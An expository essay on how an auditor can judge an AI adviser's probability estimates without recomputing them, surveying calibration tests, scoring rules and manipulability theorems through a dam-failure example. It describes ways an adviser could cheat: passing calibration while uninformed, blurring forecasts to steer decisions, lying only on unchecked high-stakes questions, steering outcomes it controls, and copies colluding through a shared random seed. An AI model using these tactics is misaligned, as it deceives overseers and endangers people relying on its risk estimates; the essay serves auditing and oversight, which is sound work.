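# Auditing an AI adviser's probability estimates when the auditor cannot recompute them

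## What an auditor can and cannot check in a probability

Auditing a probability estimate means judging whether a stated probability is credible without knowing the correct figure. The task is familiar from weather forecasting, as is the worry that forecasters who know they will be tested will report whatever passes the test. *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) traces that worry back to 1950. The task becomes harder when the estimate comes from an AI system, here called the adviser, that knows or computes more than anyone who relies on it. The auditor is the person, institution or weaker program that checks the adviser's probabilities but cannot recompute them. Statisticians, economists and computer scientists have each developed partial solutions, ranging from records of past forecasts to mathematical proofs.

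### The case of the dam

Suppose an adviser tells a government agency that a dam has a 3 per cent chance of failing within twenty years, or about 0.15 per cent a year if the risk is spread evenly. The Bureau of Reclamation, which is responsible for 360 dams and dikes in the western United States, sets out thresholds for such estimates in its *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022). The justification for action grows once the estimated chance of failure exceeds one in 10,000 a year, or roughly 0.2 per cent over twenty years. Where a failure could kill a hundred people, the threshold drops to one in 100,000 a year. The adviser's figure is about fifteen times the higher threshold, so an agency that believed it would start planning investigations and repairs. If the adviser had said 0.1 per cent, the agency might have left the dam alone.

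Whether or not the dam fails within twenty years, the result will not refute the adviser's estimate. The adviser gave survival a probability of 97 per cent, and a dam exactly at the Bureau's laxer threshold would have a 99.8 per cent chance of surviving, so survival would hardly help the auditor tell the two estimates apart. Failure would not refute the adviser either, because events with a 3 per cent chance do sometimes happen. It would count against an estimate of 0.2 per cent, but it would fit an estimate of 30 per cent even better than one of 3 per cent. If the agency repairs the dam because of the warning, nobody will learn whether it would have failed without the repair.

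An auditor can test estimates like these when there are many of them. If the adviser had given each of the Bureau's 360 structures a 3 per cent chance of failing within twenty years, it would have predicted about eleven failures, whereas the threshold rate implies less than one. Counting the failures could settle that disagreement, though slowly. A single event can't be tested this way. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) discusses Barack Obama's remark that the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound was a "55/45 situation" and asks whether the outcome justified the assessment in any sense. Bin Laden was there, but that was also compatible with an estimate of 20 or 90 per cent.

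There may be no true probability to find. The dam belongs to many groups, such as earth dams, dams on fractured granite and dams of a certain age, and each group has its own failure rate. The only group that shares every feature of the dam contains just the dam itself. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) adds an example that no amount of data can resolve. In one world, the chance of rain is one half every day. In another, God chose the rainy days at random before the start of time, so the chance on any given day is 0 or 1. The rainfall records look the same in both worlds. Data can still show that one forecaster is more accurate than another. If someone predicted God's choices with a lower error than the constant forecast of one half, a person who believed that forecast would have to abandon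 it.

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, describe a population in which half the individuals will certainly have some outcome and half certainly will not, but no efficient calculation can tell the halves apart. An observer with limited computing power can do no better than estimate 50 per cent for everybody. An adviser with more computing power might justifiably estimate 2 per cent for one individual and 98 per cent for another. Disagreement with the auditor's own estimate is therefore weak evidence against the adviser, since the adviser is useful only where the two estimates differ.

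The agency may be unable to redo the adviser's calculation. The Bureau's engineers build an estimate by writing out each way a dam could fail as a chain of events, then multiplying the probability of the first event by the conditional probability of each later one. In an invented example, the reservoir reaches a critical level in a given year (1 in 10), seepage then begins to erode the foundation (1 in 10), nothing in the dam stops the erosion (1 in 2), and emergency work comes too late (3 in 10). The product is 0.15 per cent a year, the adviser's number. The engineers get most of the conditional probabilities by judgment, starting from one half or a historical frequency and adjusting for the evidence. An adviser might instead draw on every inspection report ever written about comparable dams, run a million simulated floods, and read sensor data under a contract that keeps the data from the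 agency. The agency would then lack the knowledge, the computing power or the access, and possibly all three. But the Bureau considers that an error of a factor of two or three should make little practical difference to its decisions, so the auditor only has to distinguish 3 per cent from 0.2 per cent.

Of the three, only access is something an institution can demand. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board auditing a program that predicts five-year survival. The board receives patients' files and tries to tell whether the recorded outcomes are real or drawn at random from the program's stated probabilities. If it can't, the data give it no grounds for rejecting the program. The board may see only the outcomes, or also the program's predictions, or also its answers about invented patients, or also its code. If the board sees only outcomes and predictions, a program not much larger than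 the board's own tests can always pass, however complicated the real causes of survival are. If the board can also ask about invented patients, Dwork and colleagues show that passing can require a much larger program, under plausible assumptions about computational difficulty. Their result supports a right to question the adviser as well as read its past forecasts. However, it concerns populations with many recorded outcomes, and a single dam has none.

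Expert review used to partly make up for an auditor's inability to recompute a probability. But several AI systems now forecast about as accurately as the best human forecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human baseline dates from 2024. If a respected engineer estimates 0.2 per cent and the adviser estimates 3 per cent, the auditor can no longer assume the engineer is right because of their reputation.

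### The basic terms

A forecast resolves, or reaches its resolution, when people learn whether the event happened. Statisticians also use "resolution" in an unrelated sense, for one component of a forecaster's score, as in the title of *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020).

A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, it should rain on about 30 per cent of the days given a 30 per cent chance of rain. A forecaster can be calibrated without being able to tell wet days from dry ones. Dawid describes a place where it rains every second day. One forecaster always says 50 per cent, and another has perfect foresight and says 0 or 100. Both are calibrated, but they differ in sharpness, which is how far the forecasts are from the base rate (here one half) towards 0 or 1. An auditor who looks only at the odd-numbered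 days will find the first forecaster miscalibrated, because it rains on all of those days or on none. The result of a calibration check can therefore depend on how the auditor sorts the record.

*Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) describes sharpness as a feature of the forecast only. An auditor can therefore measure it on the day the forecasts arrive, but an adviser can make its forecasts as sharp as it likes by exaggerating its confidence. The auditor can check calibration only after the outcomes are known. The usual aim in the forecasting literature is to be as sharp as possible while remaining calibrated.

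A scoring rule turns a forecast and its outcome into a grade. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, averaged over questions; lower is better. A forecast of 3 per cent scores 0.0009 if the dam survives and 0.9409 if it fails. Suppose the adviser believes the probability is *p* and reports *q*. Its expected score is

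*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The first term on the right does not depend on the report, and the second is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so an adviser gets its best expected score by reporting its true probability. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. But the incentive to report truthfully can be weak. An adviser that believes 3 per cent and reports 0.2 per cent worsens its expected score by less than 0.0008, from about 0.029. Someone who gains even slightly from the agency's inaction may accept that penalty.

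A set of probabilities is coherent if at least one probability distribution fits all of them. An adviser that gives a dam a 5 per cent chance of failing within ten years and a 3 per cent chance within twenty is incoherent, because every failure in the first ten years is also a failure in the first twenty. A trader who could bet at those odds would sell, for 5 dollars, a promise to pay 100 dollars if the dam fails within ten years, and buy the same promise for twenty years for 3 dollars. If the dam fails within ten years, the two payouts cancel. If it fails in the following ten, the trader receives 100 dollars. The trader also keeps the 2 dollar difference in price whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book, and one exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023)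 describes a test of superhuman systems that looks for violations like this one, which prove that at least one answer is wrong but not which. Coherent probabilities can also be wrong. Estimates of 0.1 per cent within ten years and 0.2 per cent within twenty are coherent, but both may be far too low.

A certificate is extra information supplied with an answer that makes the answer much easier to check than to compute. For example, finding the factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm them by multiplying. Computer scientists call a check complete if true claims pass and sound if false claims fail, each with high probability. A useful check needs both properties, since a test that accepts everything is complete but catches no false claims.

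### Three kinds of claim

The adviser's outputs differ in what evidence could count against them. Some forecasts can soon be checked against the outcome. If the adviser gives a 20 per cent chance that the reservoir will pass a given mark this month, the agency will know by the end of the month whether it did. After a few hundred such forecasts, the agency has enough of a record to meaningfully assess the adviser's calibration and score its forecasts.

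Other forecasts resolve only after the decision has been made, or never. The twenty-year figure for the dam will resolve too late, and any forecast of what would happen without repairs can never resolve once the agency has made them. According to Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), developers can generate questions and wait for the answers when forecasts cover less than about a year, but for longer forecasts they will have no outcomes to train on and must rely on human feedback.

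Some probabilities are the results of a calculation on an agreed model. Once the agency and the adviser accept a list of failure chains, a probability for each link and a distribution of floods, the chance of failure in that model is a mathematical quantity with one correct value. The adviser's figure can therefore be wrong whether or not any dam fails. The calculation may be far too large for the agency to repeat, but the agency could check the result today using a certificate or a proof. No proof can give the agency a reason to believe that the model fits the dam.

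In practice, one number combines all of these. The estimate of 0.15 per cent a year depends on a flood frequency, which an auditor can test against yearly records, and on a guess about emergency work, which can't be tested until there is an emergency. The auditor can easily check the multiplication, but that doesn't verify either input.

### Four ways to cheat

An adviser who does not know the true probabilities and only wants to pass the test can still do so. Olszewski and Sandroni formalize this with a tester, Alice, and an expert, Bob. Alice wants a test that is unlikely to reject Bob if he announces the real process behind the data. Her test is manipulable if Bob, knowing nothing about that process, can choose a theory at random in a way that makes him likely to pass whatever sequence of outcomes follows. Calibration tests are manipulable, so Alice knows the verdict before she sees any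 data and learns nothing about Bob from a pass.

Shading, by contrast, requires an adviser that knows the truth and has a stake in the decision. Such an adviser can hide information without failing a calibration test. Suppose it knows that fifty dams have a 1 per cent chance of failure and fifty others a 5 per cent chance, but it reports 3 per cent for all of them. About three of the hundred fail, which matches the forecast, but the agency never learns which fifty to repair. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) proves that, in stable random environments, this kind of blurring is the only long-run distortion a calibration test permits. The test therefore gives some protection, but blurring alone may be enough to sway the decision.

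An adviser can tell the truth where a check is likely and lie where it is not, so a good record on checked questions supports its answers to unchecked ones only if it cannot tell the two apart. In the dam example, an adviser could forecast reservoir levels faithfully for years, earn an excellent record, and then use that trust to pass off a single false figure that resolves in two decades. Forethought warns that scheming AI systems might mislead people about medium- and long-term forecasts, and probably also about short-term ones in situations the system can recognise as rare and high-stakes. The warning is inferred from experiments that the essay proposes and nobody had yet run, but the logic is sound.

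Finally, an adviser may change the outcome to fit the forecast. If it also runs the spillway gates, it can announce that the reservoir will pass a certain mark by Friday and then hold back water until it does. Sometimes the announcement is enough, as when a forecast of a bank run starts one. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* mentions such self-affecting prophecies only in a footnote, arguing that AI forecasters would first have to be very trusted. That may be right for forecasts addressed to the public, but an adviser to a single agency needs only that agency's trust, or direct control over the outcome.

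An adviser makes an honest error when it reports exactly what it computes but the result is wrong because of poor data, a bad model or a fault in its code. Fluri and colleagues found that Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human, sometimes gave very different winning chances to positions that were mirror images of each other, although this gave it no advantage. An auditor cannot tell from a single wrong number whether the adviser cheated or made a mistake, and a test that exposes cheating will often expose mistakes as well. Changing the test does not change where the mistakes are, so random spot checks find them about as often as they occur. But a cheating adviser puts its false reports where it expects no check, so an auditor who has to allow for cheating must assume that the adviser knows the test.

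## Checking calibration against an adviser that knows nothing

An adviser's past forecasts seem the obvious evidence for judging its next one. The auditor can compare them with outcomes without access to the adviser's data or code, usually with a calibration test.

### How the test works

Suppose an adviser has stated on each of 400 days the chance that a reservoir will pass a certain mark, always in tenths. The auditor sorts the days by the stated chance. The adviser said 10 per cent on 200 days, 50 per cent on 100 days and 80 per cent on the other 100. The auditor then counts how often the reservoir passed the mark in each group, and finds 30, 50 and 70 days, or 15, 50 and 70 per cent of the time. The gaps between forecast and frequency are 0.05, 0 and 0.1. The auditor squares the gaps, weights each by its group's share of the 400 days and adds them up, which gives 0.00375. Foster and Vohra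 (2011), in *Calibration*, write this score after *t* forecasts as

*C* = Σ (*ρ*(*p*) − *p*)² × *n*(*p*)/*t*.

The sum runs over every figure *p* that the adviser used, *n*(*p*) is the number of times it used that figure, and *ρ*(*p*) is the fraction of those times that the event happened. A perfectly calibrated record scores zero.

The test works well on forecasters who are not trying to beat it. Foster and Vohra quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock on pundits he studied between 1985 and 2005. The optimists gave rosy scenarios a 65 per cent chance, and 15 per cent of them came true. The pessimists gave bleak scenarios a 70 per cent chance, and 12 per cent came true. The squared gaps between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies are 0.25 and 0.34, far too large to be bad luck over many forecasts.

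Dawid proved in 1982 that if an adviser always states the true chance of the next event, given everything that has happened so far, its calibration score tends to zero with probability one. The events need not be independent, and their chances may change from day to day. Whenever the true chance is 30 per cent, the outcome is like the toss of a coin that lands heads 30 per cent of the time, and over a long record the errors in either direction average out. A short record calls for some tolerance, because on 100 days with a true 30 per cent chance of rain, it will usually rain on between 21 and 39 of them.

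An informed adviser will pass the calibration check if it reports honestly, and may pass even if it slightly distorts its reports. An adviser with no information at all can also pass.

### Passing without knowledge

The easiest way to cheat a calibration test is to state the base rate every time, like Dawid's forecaster who always says 50 per cent where it rains every second day. That forecaster gets a perfect score of zero. An adviser that says 10 per cent before each dry day and 90 per cent before each wet one scores 0.01, so the test ranks it lower, even though its forecasts are more useful for planning around the rain.

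This cheat requires knowing the base rate, but an adviser can pass a crude enough test without knowing even that. Suppose the auditor compares only the average forecast with the overall frequency of rain. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, describe an adviser that starts with a forecast of 50 per cent. Each day after that, it says 100 per cent if its forecasts so far add up to less than the number of rainy days, and 0 if they add up to more. The two totals never differ by more than one half, so after 100 days the average forecast is within half a percentage point of the frequency of rain, whatever the weather.

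This trick fails when the forecasts are sorted by value, and so does every other fixed rule on at least some sequences. If it rains whenever the rule gives less than 50 per cent and stays dry whenever the rule gives 50 or more, the forecasts in every group differ from the observed frequency of rain by at least 50 percentage points. The adviser can avoid this by making its forecasts partly random, so that the weather cannot depend on the forecast it is about to give.

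*Expressible inspections* (Hu and Shmaya, 2013) gives an example that can be followed by hand. The auditor awards a penalty point when the forecast and the outcome fall on opposite sides of one half, and a credit when they fall on the same side. The adviser fails if its penalties exceed its credits by more than a set amount per day. An uninformed adviser forecasts only 25 or 75 per cent and keeps a tally of net penalties for each, counting a negative tally as zero. It then picks its next forecast at random, favouring the figure with the lower tally. If the tally is six for 75 per cent and two for 25 per cent, it forecasts 25 per cent with probability 6/8 and 75 per cent with probability 2/8.

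If it rains, the tally of two rises by a point with probability 3/4, and the tally of six falls by a point with probability 1/4. Weighted by the size of the tallies, the expected change is 2 × 3/4 − 6 × 1/4 = 0. If it stays dry, the signs are reversed and the sum is again zero. The weather therefore cannot systematically push the tallies up. The sum of their squares grows by at most one a day on average, so the tallies grow no faster than the square root of the number of days. After 10,000 days, an adviser that has learned nothing about rain has an expected excess of penalties of at most about 141 points, or 0.014 a day.

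Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that the full calibration test has the same weakness. On any sequence of outcomes, an adviser that randomises its forecasts can make its score arbitrarily small with probability arbitrarily close to one, if the record is long enough. This holds even if an opponent chooses each day's weather after seeing all the adviser's earlier forecasts.

The proof in Foster and Vohra's survey treats forecasting as a game between the adviser and an imaginary opponent, Nature, who chooses the weather. The game lasts a fixed number of days, and the adviser may forecast only 0, 1/*k*, 2/*k* and so on up to 1, so each player has a finite, though enormous, list of complete plans. Each may choose among their plans at random. The adviser's loss is its calibration score.

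Suppose Nature must reveal its plan before the adviser chooses, including the odds of any random choices but not how they will turn out. The adviser can then work out the chance of rain each day, given the weather so far, and state it to the nearest 1/*k*. By Dawid's argument, its expected score will be at most 1/*k*. This is unsurprising, since the adviser knows Nature's plan.

This surprising result follows from the minimax theorem in game theory. In a finite game where one player's loss is the other's gain, and both can randomise, it makes no difference which player reveals its plan first. If the adviser can keep its expected loss below 1/*k* when Nature reveals its plan first, it can also do so when it reveals its own plan first. It therefore has a single randomised plan that works against every sequence of weather, and it can derive that plan from the rules of the game without knowing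 anything about the weather.

An adviser that knows nothing needs to learn each outcome before making its next forecast in order to appear calibrated. An auditor could prevent this by demanding a thousand forecasts in one batch, but then Dawid's guarantee for honest advisers would no longer apply. For example, if one unusually wet year affects all thousand events, an adviser that gave the correct chance for each may still look badly calibrated.

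A stricter auditor can compare forecasts with frequencies on chosen subsets of days. Suppose the weather alternates between two wet days and two dry ones, and the adviser always says 50 per cent. The forecasts match the frequency of rain overall, on odd days and on even days, but not on days that follow two dry ones, when it always rains. Adding such checks does not solve the problem, because Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra showed in 2003 that an uninformed adviser can eventually pass any countable collection of them at once, including every check that a computer program could carry out. As Foster and Vohra put it, calibration guarantees that at some distant date the forecasts will fit the outcomes already seen, but not that they will fit later ones.

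### Why a better test does not help

Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that an uninformed adviser can also pass tests other than calibration. Suppose a test reaches a verdict by a fixed date and has at least a 1 − *ε* chance of passing an adviser that states the true probabilities, whatever they are. Then an uninformed adviser can randomise its forecasts so that it passes with probability at least 1 − *ε* on every sequence of outcomes. The proof again uses a game against Nature, which the adviser wins by passing the test. If the adviser knew Nature's plan, it could report the true probabilities and win with probability at least 1 − *ε*. The minimax theorem then implies that some randomised strategy does as well without knowing the plan.

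Olszewski and Sandroni showed that an adviser that knows nothing can still pass a test with no deadline, as long as each rejection depends only on the outcomes and forecasts up to that day. Proper scoring rules don't solve the problem either. An auditor can use them to rank two advisers, but to judge one adviser alone, the auditor would need to know what score the true probabilities would earn, which depends on how unpredictable the events are.

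These theorems apply when the auditor is willing to pass an adviser that reports the true probabilities, whatever they are, judges one adviser at a time, and ignores what the adviser would have forecast if events had gone differently. The adviser must also know the test and have enough computing power to find its randomised plan.

Keeping the test secret helps less than one might expect. If the auditor picks a test by lottery and the adviser knows the odds, the adviser can treat the lottery as a single test and pass that. If it doesn't know the odds, it can't prepare for every possible lottery. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, give an example with two days of weather, which can unfold in four ways. There are four tests, one for each sequence. A test rejects the adviser only if its sequence occurs and the adviser gave that sequence a probability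 below 5/8. The adviser can't give 5/8 to more than one sequence at once, so however it randomises, at least one sequence gets that much no more than a quarter of the time. If that sequence occurs and the auditor is using its test, the adviser passes with probability at most 1/4. An adviser that knew the test could guarantee itself a probability close to 3/8. These are poor tests, since they may reject the true probabilities more than half the time, but they show that secrecy has some value. To benefit from it, the auditor would have to keep the adviser from guessing even how tests are chosen.

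### Asking what the adviser would have said

An auditor can ask for a complete theory at the start, with a forecast for every day after every possible history. It would have to include the chance of rain on Wednesday after two wet days, after two dry days and so on, although only one of these histories will happen. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg showed in 2006 that some tests using such forecasts cannot be gamed by any form of randomising. Their proof assumed the continuum hypothesis, a statement about infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. Olszewski and Sandroni constructed a test without this assumption.

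Before receiving the theory, the auditor fixes an infinite list of outcome sequences, chosen so that every finite history is the beginning of at least one of them. It then marks out a region around each listed sequence, containing all other sequences that agree with it up to some day. It uses the theory to choose that day, making it late enough that the theory gives all the regions together a tiny probability. Roughly speaking, the auditor rejects the theory if the outcomes fall in one of these regions, which is unlikely if the theory is true. A cheating adviser can draw its theory at random, but all the theories it might draw have rejection regions around the same listed sequences. Close enough to those sequences, the regions overlap, so on some outcomes almost any theory the adviser could have drawn will fail.

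The protection is weak in practice. Olszewski and Sandroni proved that under any test that passes an adviser who reports the true probabilities, an uninformed adviser can delay rejection for as many periods as it chooses. The test therefore doesn't protect an auditor with a fixed deadline, however distant, from an adviser that plans for that deadline. Even with unlimited data, the adviser can take any probability distribution over sequences of outcomes and make itself likely to pass on a set of sequences that has almost all of that distribution's probability. Olszewski and Sandroni claim only that their test could catch an uninformed adviser, not that it is likely to.

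Demanding a complete theory may still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as finding incoherent answers. But an adviser that cannot predict in March what estimates it will give in June has no complete theory to provide.

### Ruling out some answers in advance

The auditor can also stop guaranteeing that an adviser who reports the true probabilities will pass, whatever those probabilities are. Olszewski and Sandroni consider a test that rejects any adviser whose forecasts are too often close to 50 per cent. For any other adviser, the auditor multiplies together the probabilities that the adviser gave to what happened, and does the same for a rival that always says 50 per cent. To pass, the adviser's product must be, for example, at least 100 times the rival's.

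An informed adviser passes quickly when the true chances are far from 50 per cent. If they are always 10 or 90 per cent, an honest adviser's lead over the coin grows by a factor of about 1.44 a day on average. The lead typically reaches 100 in about two weeks, but the auditor should wait longer because some honest advisers will be unlucky.

An uninformed adviser cannot be sure of passing. If fair coins decided the weather, any theory would have at most a 1 per cent chance of a hundredfold lead over the coin, and drawing a theory at random would not improve the odds. So on at least one sequence of weather, the adviser has at most a 1 per cent chance of passing. The adviser cannot rule out a process that is certain to produce that sequence, because the permitted truths include processes whose probabilities are all 0 or 1.

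This guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because it ensures only that the adviser fails under some permitted truth, which may be nothing like the world the auditor cares about. An adviser that gives every dam a 1 per cent chance of failing this year nearly doubles its lead over the coin with each dam that survives, and passes after seven. It can do this knowing only that dams rarely fail, which everyone already knows. The auditor would need to compare it with a better rival than a coin, such as the historical failure rate.

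Some restrictions on the permitted truths don't help the auditor. Olszewski and Sandroni showed that an adviser can still delay rejection if the set of permitted processes is closed and includes every lottery between two of its members. The restriction behind their successful test fails this condition because it excludes the fair coin. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, study processes in which the order of wet and dry days carries no information. This assumption is strong, but it meets the condition, so every test on a finite record remains manipulable. A test that resists manipulation does exist for an infinite record, but it relies on the exact long-run frequency of rain, and even a hundred decimal places would not be enough.

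Nabil Al-Najjar and colleagues have proposed a restriction that allows the adviser more room for honest uncertainty. As Foster and Vohra describe it, the auditor assumes that the process can be learned from data and that learning eventually ends. The adviser must name a date by which it will know enough to make sharp predictions about later frequencies. An uninformed adviser cannot reliably pass this test. For the dam, though, the adviser could honestly name a date long after the agency must decide.

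### Bringing in a second adviser

Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, propose a test for comparing advisers called cross-calibration. The auditor groups the record by the combination of forecasts the advisers gave, using intervals such as 30 to 40 per cent in place of exact figures, and checks each adviser within each group. Suppose one adviser regularly gives a 40 per cent chance that unemployment will rise next month when the other gives 30 per cent. The auditor collects all the months with this pair of forecasts and counts how often unemployment rose. The frequency cannot settle at both 40 and 30 per cent, so at least one adviser must fail the test.

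An adviser that states the true probabilities passes with probability one, whatever the others do. If such an adviser is present, an uninformed one can pass only if its forecasts eventually stay close to the informed adviser's. But the advisers announce their forecasts simultaneously, so the uninformed one cannot copy. Feinberg and Stewart show that the uninformed adviser fails for all but a topologically small set of true processes. This result doesn't give the auditor a probability of catching it, because a topologically small set need not have a small probability.

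The test can take a long time. Distinguishing 40 from 30 per cent with an error rate of about one in forty takes roughly 360 disagreements. With monthly unemployment figures, that would take thirty years even if every month produced a disagreement.

If none of the advisers is informed, the auditor can use a stricter version of the test, which two uninformed advisers can pass together only on a small set of outcome sequences. This version will occasionally reject a true expert. Feinberg and Stewart assume that the advisers cannot coordinate their random choices. If they can, they may act as a single adviser and both pass. Two copies of the same AI system could easily do this by using the same random seed, so a second opinion from the same model adds no protection against this kind of cheating.

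Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein compare two advisers by the probability each gave to the full sequence of outcomes. When one adviser is informed, there is a fixed limit on how long their method needs, which cross-calibration lacks. But their method always picks a winner, even when neither adviser knows anything.

### Making the uninformed decline the job

So far the adviser has faced no penalty for failing the test. Olszewski and Sandroni ask whether a contract could deter uninformed advisers. Suppose an adviser earns 10 for delivering a theory and pays 100 if the test rejects it, and the test rejects a true theory 5 per cent of the time. An informed adviser expects to earn 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 5, so it accepts the contract. But if the test is manipulable, an uninformed adviser can also keep its chance of rejection to about 5 per cent, so it accepts too. A penalty large enough to deter the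 uninformed adviser would also deter the informed one.

With a nonmanipulable test, the uninformed adviser can no longer guarantee itself a profit. It will decline the contract if it judges it by the worst possible outcome. A less pessimistic adviser may accept, so whether the contract deters uninformed advisers depends on their attitude to uncertainty as well as on the test.

Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, get further by defining an expert as someone who knows how to find out more, even if they start out as uncertain as anyone else. They note that in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, people who revised their forecasts more often became more accurate over time, although how often they revised was unrelated to the accuracy of their first forecasts. If experts cannot learn after signing a contract, no contract that every expert would accept can keep out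 a charlatan. If they can learn, a simple contract may keep charlatans out. The adviser receives a fee, names the outcome it considers least likely, and pays a penalty if that outcome occurs.

In one example, there are two possible outcomes and two candidate models, each of which gives a different outcome a 75 per cent chance. An expert can run a pilot study that points to the right model three times in four. If both models seem equally likely at first, a charlatan pays the penalty half the time, while an expert who follows the pilot study pays it three times in eight. Suppose the fee is 90, the penalty is 200 and the pilot study costs 10. The expert expects to earn 90 − 75 − 10 = 5. The charlatan expects 90 − 100 = −10, and so declines the offer.

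But a charlatan who is confident that one outcome has less than a 45 per cent chance will still accept the contract. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to every expert can deter every charlatan, whatever the charlatan's beliefs. The penalty also has to fall on someone who minds paying it. For an AI adviser that would presumably be its developer, and the agency would have to wait for the outcome before collecting anything.

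### Making the cheat expensive to compute

The minimax proof shows that a way to cheat exists, but not that an adviser could find it in a reasonable time. Even in a twenty-day game with forecasts in tenths, the adviser has 11 to the power of about a million complete plans to choose from. The size of this search doesn't protect calibration tests, because according to Hu and Shmaya, researchers have found a fast cheating algorithm for every one of them. Other kinds of test may be harder to beat.

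*The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006) first describes a test for an auditor with more computing power than the adviser. The auditor simulates the adviser and writes down, day by day, whichever outcome the adviser considers no more likely than the other. After twenty days, the adviser has given the resulting sequence a probability of at most one in a million. If that sequence occurs, the auditor rejects any adviser that gave it a very low probability, including the simulated one. An adviser that states the true probabilities is almost certain to pass, because a sequence it considers very unlikely will almost certainly not occur. Fortnow and Vohra extend the test to all advisers below a given level of computing power at once, but it always needs more computation than the advisers it catches, so an auditor who cannot recompute the adviser's estimates cannot use it.

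Their factoring test does not have this drawback. The auditor reads the outcomes as binary digits, with rain as 1 and dry weather as 0. The first digits encode a number, and the auditor checks whether the rest encode its prime factors. If they don't, the adviser passes. Otherwise, the auditor looks up the probability that the adviser gave to those later digits once the number was known, and rejects the adviser if it was below a threshold such as 1 per cent.

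Suppose the daily weather, read as binary digits, gives 8,051 and then its factors, 97 and 83. An adviser that said 50 per cent every day gave the factors' fourteen digits a probability of one in 16,384, and fails. An adviser that could factor 8,051 might have put half its probability on the correct factors and spread the rest over the other possibilities, and would pass. An informed, honest adviser rarely fails, because if the true chance of the factors appearing is below 1 per cent, it will say so and fail only if they appear anyway.

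To pass on every sequence, an uninformed adviser must give the correct factors at least a 1 per cent chance, whatever number comes up. Anyone could then factor the number by drawing digits at random from the adviser's forecasts a few hundred times and multiplying to check each attempt, so a way to cheat would also be a way to factor. No known method quickly factors numbers hundreds of digits long on an ordinary computer, and much of modern cryptography depends on this difficulty. The auditor only has to multiply the factors and check that they are prime, so the test takes little computation even when the adviser has far more computing power.

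Fortnow and Vohra go further with a test based on interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover convinces a weaker verifier by answering random questions. Here the outcomes encode a problem followed by a complete exchange of questions and answers. The auditor rejects the adviser if the exchange would convince the verifier, the adviser had not foreseen the random questions, and it gave the prover's answers a very low probability. An adviser that passes without knowing anything about the outcomes in advance must be able to predict a successful prover's answers, so it could act as the prover and solve every problem in the class PSPACE. This class contains all problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and computer scientists believe that many of them are harder than factoring. The test runs in time proportional to the length of the record.

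These results show that an adviser that knows nothing about the weather needs a lot of computing power to pass, but one with enough power could still do so. Foster and Vohra conclude that people should be sceptical when a very complicated forecaster passes a simple test, which describes most audits of an advanced AI system. The factoring test also passes almost every adviser unless the outcomes encode a factorisation, and real weather never will. Fortnow and Vohra argue that Sandroni's theorem has little relevance to practical forecasting, because the algorithms that could cheat a test must be extremely complex. They have shown that such complexity is necessary for specially designed tests, but an auditor would still need a test that is both hard to cheat and informative about dams.

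Hu and Shmaya drop the limit on running time and construct a test that no computer program can be sure of passing. The auditor goes through a list of all possible programs and finds for each a sequence of outcomes to which the program gives a very low probability. If one of these sequences occurs, the auditor rejects an adviser that gave it too low a probability. The auditor makes the thresholds stricter as it moves down the list, so the total chance of rejecting an adviser that reports the true probabilities stays small. An adviser could beat every test of this kind if it could solve the halting problem, which means deciding for any program whether it will ever stop, but no computer can do this.

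This helps the auditor less than it seems to, because although every AI system is a computer program, the test has no deadline. Hu and Shmaya also point out that for any test with a fixed end date, a program can find a way to cheat by searching through a finite set of strategies. The search may be too slow to be practical, but an auditor who counts on that is again relying on the adviser's limited computing power.

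Chung, Lui and Pass (2013) show in *Can theories be tested?* that when an efficient process produces the events, an efficient but completely uninformed adviser can pass every efficient test that an adviser reporting the true probabilities would pass. A process is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the record. This result seems to conflict with the factoring test, since an efficient process could generate two primes, publish their product and reveal the primes only afterwards. Presumably the theorem concerns processes whose next outcome is easy to generate from the public record alone. Rain and reservoir levels have hidden causes, but nobody has shown that these include anything as hard to work out as the factors of a large number. Until someone does, an auditor should assume that a capable adviser has enough computing power to cheat.

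## What an informed adviser can hide behind a calibrated record

An adviser that knows the true probabilities may have an incentive to report something else. If its developer earns money whenever the agency takes a certain action, the adviser gains from forecasts that lead to that action. It can often give such forecasts and still pass a calibration test.

### Blurring the forecasts

In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, Atulya Jain and Vianney Perchet study this problem as a game. Each day the adviser announces a probability of rain, knowing the true chance given the weather so far. The user knows nothing about the weather or the adviser's strategy, and only checks whether past forecasts match past frequencies within a margin that shrinks as the record grows. If they match, the user treats the new forecast as the true chance and chooses the best action for it. If they don't, the user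 ignores the forecast and the adviser incurs a penalty for that day.

In Jain and Perchet's example, each day's weather has an 80 per cent chance of matching the previous day's. The true chance of rain is therefore 80 per cent after a wet day and 20 per cent after a dry one. They compare three sets of forecasts for the same ten days. The truthful forecasts pass the calibration test, because it rains on four of the five days given 80 per cent and one of the five given 20 per cent. Forecasts of 60 and 40 per cent also pass, because it rains on three of the five days given 60 per cent and two of the five given 40 per cent. Forecasts of 100 and 0 per cent fail, because one of the five days given 100 per cent stays dry.

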